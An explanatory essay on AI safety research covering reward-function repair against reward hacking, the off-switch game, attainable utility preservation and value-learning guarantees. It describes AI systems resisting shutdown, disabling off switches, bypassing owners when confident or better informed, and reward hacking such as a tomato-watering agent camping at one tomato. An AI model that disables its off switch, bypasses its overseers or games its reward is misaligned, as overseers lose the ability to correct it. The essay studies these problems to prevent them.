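In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and two co-authors present an algorithm that uses feedback on observed behaviour to correct a reward function. A designer writes the function and supplies a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. The algorithm trains an AI on the function and shows people pairs of runs, one by the AI and one by the reference policy. It uses their preferences to learn a correction, adds this to the function, retrains the AI and repeats the process.

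If people prefer the reference run but the function scores the AI's run higher, the algorithm could either lower the AI run's score or raise the reference run's score. It leans towards lowering the AI run's score, because most known cases of reward hacking come from functions that reward something too much. Where the function already matches people's preferences, the algorithm is designed to leave it unchanged.

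Suppose an AI can choose among four plans, and the reference policy always follows plan B.

| Plan | Score under the designer's function | Score under the intended function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B (reference) | 2 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

The AI picks A, and people say they prefer B. The algorithm lowers A's score below 2, so the AI next picks C, which is the best plan. If the algorithm had raised B's score above 10 instead, the AI would have copied the reference policy. But if D were really worth 20, the AI would still settle on C, because people prefer C to B and the function already ranks C above B, so nobody would ever test D.

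Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, once the AI's policy stops changing it scores at least as high as the reference policy under the intended function. People must compare every run that the two policies could produce, judge each run by its regret, and make no mistakes. The corrected function must also agree with all their answers. Under that function, no reference run beats the AI's own runs, so people can't have judged any reference run to be better. If the reference policy is tolerable, the final AI would therefore be tolerable too, whatever function the designers started from. But the theorem doesn't show that the policy will stop changing, and the policies the algorithm tries along the way can be much worse.

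A variant that sometimes compares other pairs of policies has a limit on its total regret, provided that a run's value is a weighted sum of known features. The limit grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds raises it about tenfold. The average regret per round therefore falls towards zero, but a single round could still be disastrous. If the limit were 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, the average would be at most 0.1, yet one round could account for the whole 1,000.

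The experiments used the simpler version, which the regret limit doesn't cover. The four tasks were traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and watering tomatoes. Simulated people made between 361 and 6,241 comparisons per round. The repaired functions produced policies that beat the reference policy on every task, and the method's final scores matched or beat those of every rival. Learning a function from comparisons alone was less stable. In the tomato task, one function learned this way from 1,800 comparisons rewarded the agent whenever it stood at a tomato, so the agent stayed at one tomato and left the others dry.

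A random reference policy worked about as well, because the reference is there to provide a contrast. The guarantee then gives little assurance, since performing only as well as a random policy may not be tolerable. In the tomato task, however, a random starting reward function was too poor to repair. In the glucose task, a new policy trained on the repaired function for much longer than the earlier policies eventually got worse, probably because the comparisons had corrected only the errors that less optimised policies could find.

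### Why an uncertain AI might leave its off switch alone

Designers can retrain a simulated agent whenever they like, but a more capable AI might have a reason to stop them. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this problem using an assistance game, in which a person and an AI share a payoff set by the person's reward function, which the AI doesn't know. In their game, a robot with a plan has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its owner. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can wait and let its owner decide whether to press the off switch.

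Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to its owner and is 60 per cent sure that it's worth 10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the owner always allows a good plan and stops a bad one, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

The last column of the table assumes that the owner makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs 10% of the time |
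|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the owner is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The robot's goal is to satisfy its owner's preferences, so if she presses the switch, it learns that the plan was bad and loses nothing by stopping.

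If the owner can make mistakes, waiting helps the robot in this example only when her error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. That can be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a very confident robot will also bypass a competent adult. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a similar proof that, if the person is not fully rational, the AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

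Designers can't solve this by making the AI as unsure as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Greater uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that the AI must allow for incomplete preferences, since people may have no ranking for some pairs of outcomes.

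### When the reason to defer disappears

A settled AI is always in the bottom row of the table. Suppose it has learned R2 from the four-plan example, while the intended function is R1. It aims to carry out plan B, which scores 10 under R2 and −20 under R1. People would be right to stop it, but stopping it would lower its score under R2 by 10, so it has a reason to disable the switch in a case where people need to use it.

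An AI that starts out uncertain about its reward function can become certain by learning, and then lose its reason to defer to people. This does little harm if it has learned the intended function, because it already does what people want. It is dangerous if the AI becomes certain of the wrong function, which can happen when the intended one is not among the candidates it considers.

Suppose the AI plans to build on a hill because none of its candidate reward functions includes the view, and the plan scores 10 under every candidate. When people who value the view press the off switch, the AI can explain this only as a mistake, so it raises its estimate of how often people err and becomes less willing to wait next time. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli credit Ryan Carey with showing in 2018 that the assistance-game approach needs a correct description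 of the possible human reward functions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. In the 60 per cent row, waiting for an owner who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 5. If the robot could learn the truth by itself and doing so reduced its payoff by 0.5, disabling the switch would be worth 5.5. The owner would benefit too, but only if the robot's investigation were as reliable as the robot believed.

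Differences in knowledge can give even a well-meaning AI a reason to bypass a rational person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) describes an AI that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

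| User's version | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the user's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The user and the AI do better if the AI runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for 2.0, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An AI that could tell the user everything it knew could always leave the decision to her, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the AI defer less.

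The AI's bypass in this game helps the user on average, but a harmful bypass would look the same to a supervisor observing from outside.

### Keeping other goals within reach

An AI that accepts every correction can still do damage that correcting it won't undo. Turner and colleagues describe a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of an error in its reward function. Its designers can fix the function immediately, but that doesn't repair the equipment.

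Their method, attainable utility preservation, adds a set of auxiliary reward functions. The AI doesn't pursue these, but it keeps track of how well it could. Write Qᵢ(a) for the best score it could still reach under auxiliary function i after taking action a. The penalty for the action is

penalty(a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|,

and the AI's reward for the action becomes

learned reward − λ × penalty(a) / (sum over i of Qᵢ(do nothing)),

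where λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose a robot that does nothing could still score 10 under each of four auxiliary functions. A short route to its goal would break a machine, reducing two of these scores to 4 and 6. The scores fall by 6 + 4 = 10 in total, which is a quarter of the original 40. Multiplying that quarter by λ, which is 0.67 by default in the experiments, gives a penalty of about 0.17. If the short route earns 1 and a longer route that changes nothing earns 0.9, the robot takes the longer route, because the short one is worth only about 0.83 after the penalty.

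No term in the penalty is negative, so an action with a penalty of 0.5 can't lower the best attainable score under any auxiliary function by more than 0.5, compared with doing nothing. This limit applies to every function in the set, so nobody has to know which one is the intended function, though small losses can add up over many actions.

The intended reward function doesn't have to be in the set. Breaking a machine interferes with many different goals, so an AI that stays able to pursue several unrelated ones will probably stay able to pursue the intended one. Turner and colleagues support this with experiments, and their proofs show only that the AI's learning process converges. The method also protects only what the AI could achieve later, so an action that hurts someone without affecting the AI's future abilities carries no penalty.

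They tested the method in five small grid worlds, usually with 30 auxiliary functions chosen at random. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner where it could not be retrieved, bumped into a person, and disabled its off switch. The full version of the new method avoided all these side effects and passed the other two tests, which checked for perverse behaviour such as saving a vase and then breaking it. In the crate test, as few as five random functions were enough.

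The off-switch test was the hardest. A version that penalised only losses of ability failed, because avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can do. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world, failed because it compared actions one step at a time. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 for every step on which the agent is running, and each step's reward counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Running forever then has a value of 250. If the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, doing nothing on the first step lowers that value by only 1, because the agent can still disable the switch on the second. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore 1, when it should be about 250. Agents that compared longer sequences of actions did not disable the switch.

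Overman and Bayati note that the original method requires the best attainable score under every auxiliary function, and gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their own method relies on overseers' judgements instead, so its results don't show whether preserving an AI's options would protect people outside a grid world.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) and *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) both object that the method protects the agent's own future options rather than people's. Suppose an AI already controls every machine in a factory and removes the staff's manual controls. If it doesn't expect the staff to use those controls, its own abilities stay the same and the penalty is close to 0, but the staff can no longer intervene.

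*From Emergence to Reversibility* concerns groups of AI agents that an organisation has come to depend on. Shutting everything down would satisfy any limit on risk but end the service, so supervisors need ways to intervene that keep it running. The paper proposes studying when a system's growth removes one of these options and when it removes them all.

### Mistakes that come before the learning

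Even with a perfect method for learning what people want, the AI starts out ignorant. The forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* imagines an AI that interprets evidence about human values correctly. Even this AI would become convinced that everyone was better off dead if it received a certain sequence of observations. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and there is a tiny chance that they would write that sequence, so nobody can prove that the AI is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. In the long run, however, the AI could learn how often bits flip and allow for it.

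The post's author is willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays and uses them to ask what kind of guarantee researchers should aim for. One commenter replied that the argument shows only that a better proof is lacking, and that in simple environments it should be possible to prove that the AI is probably close to optimal by a given date. Even with such a proof, the AI could still make an irreversible mistake before that date.

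A guarantee that an AI becomes safe in the limit can also allow a high risk over its whole lifetime. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible mistake on its first day. If the chance on day n is 1 per cent divided by n², the total risk never exceeds about 1.6 per cent. If it is 1 per cent divided by n, the daily risk still falls towards zero, but the total risk reaches about 7 per cent after 1,000 days and 13 per cent after a million, and keeps rising towards certainty.

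More learning doesn't solve the problem if the AI has to try an action to find out that it is disastrous. Another commenter proposes delegative reinforcement learning, in which the AI can hand any decision to a trusted adviser. The AI begins with a set of hypotheses about the world and how the adviser behaves. It takes an action itself only when it is confident enough that the adviser might have taken it, and otherwise delegates.

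The commenter assumes that the adviser never makes an irreversible mistake and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. If that chance is 1 in 20, the adviser has a 99.4 per cent chance of choosing the best action at least once in 100 independent decisions. The AI can then learn which actions are safe without trying the dangerous ones, and over a long enough future it achieves nearly the best possible result. It doesn't have to see the adviser act in exactly the same situation, because it generalises through its hypotheses. The further ahead it plans, the more cautious it has to be. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent depends on a mentor for similar reasons.

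The proof covers worlds with a finite number of states, and it makes the demanding assumption that the adviser has a perfect record. The adviser must also avoid situations where someone has corrupted the adviser or the advice channel. The commenter wants an AI that could stop a hostile one, which no human adviser could do unaided, and so allows the adviser a small chance of disaster. The assumption could be relaxed further by limiting how far the AI departs from the adviser's behaviour, much as a quantilizer does.

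Another commenter doubted that a real-world adviser could always avoid putting the best course of events out of reach. The reply was that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption that the adviser can do this should hold approximately.

The commenter who proposed delegation also suggests judging the adviser's safety by the adviser's beliefs instead of the true state of the world. The AI would then do as well as possible in the adviser's opinion, which is a much easier condition to meet. But an engineer who wrongly believed a grid's safety limits were too strict could teach the AI to loosen them.
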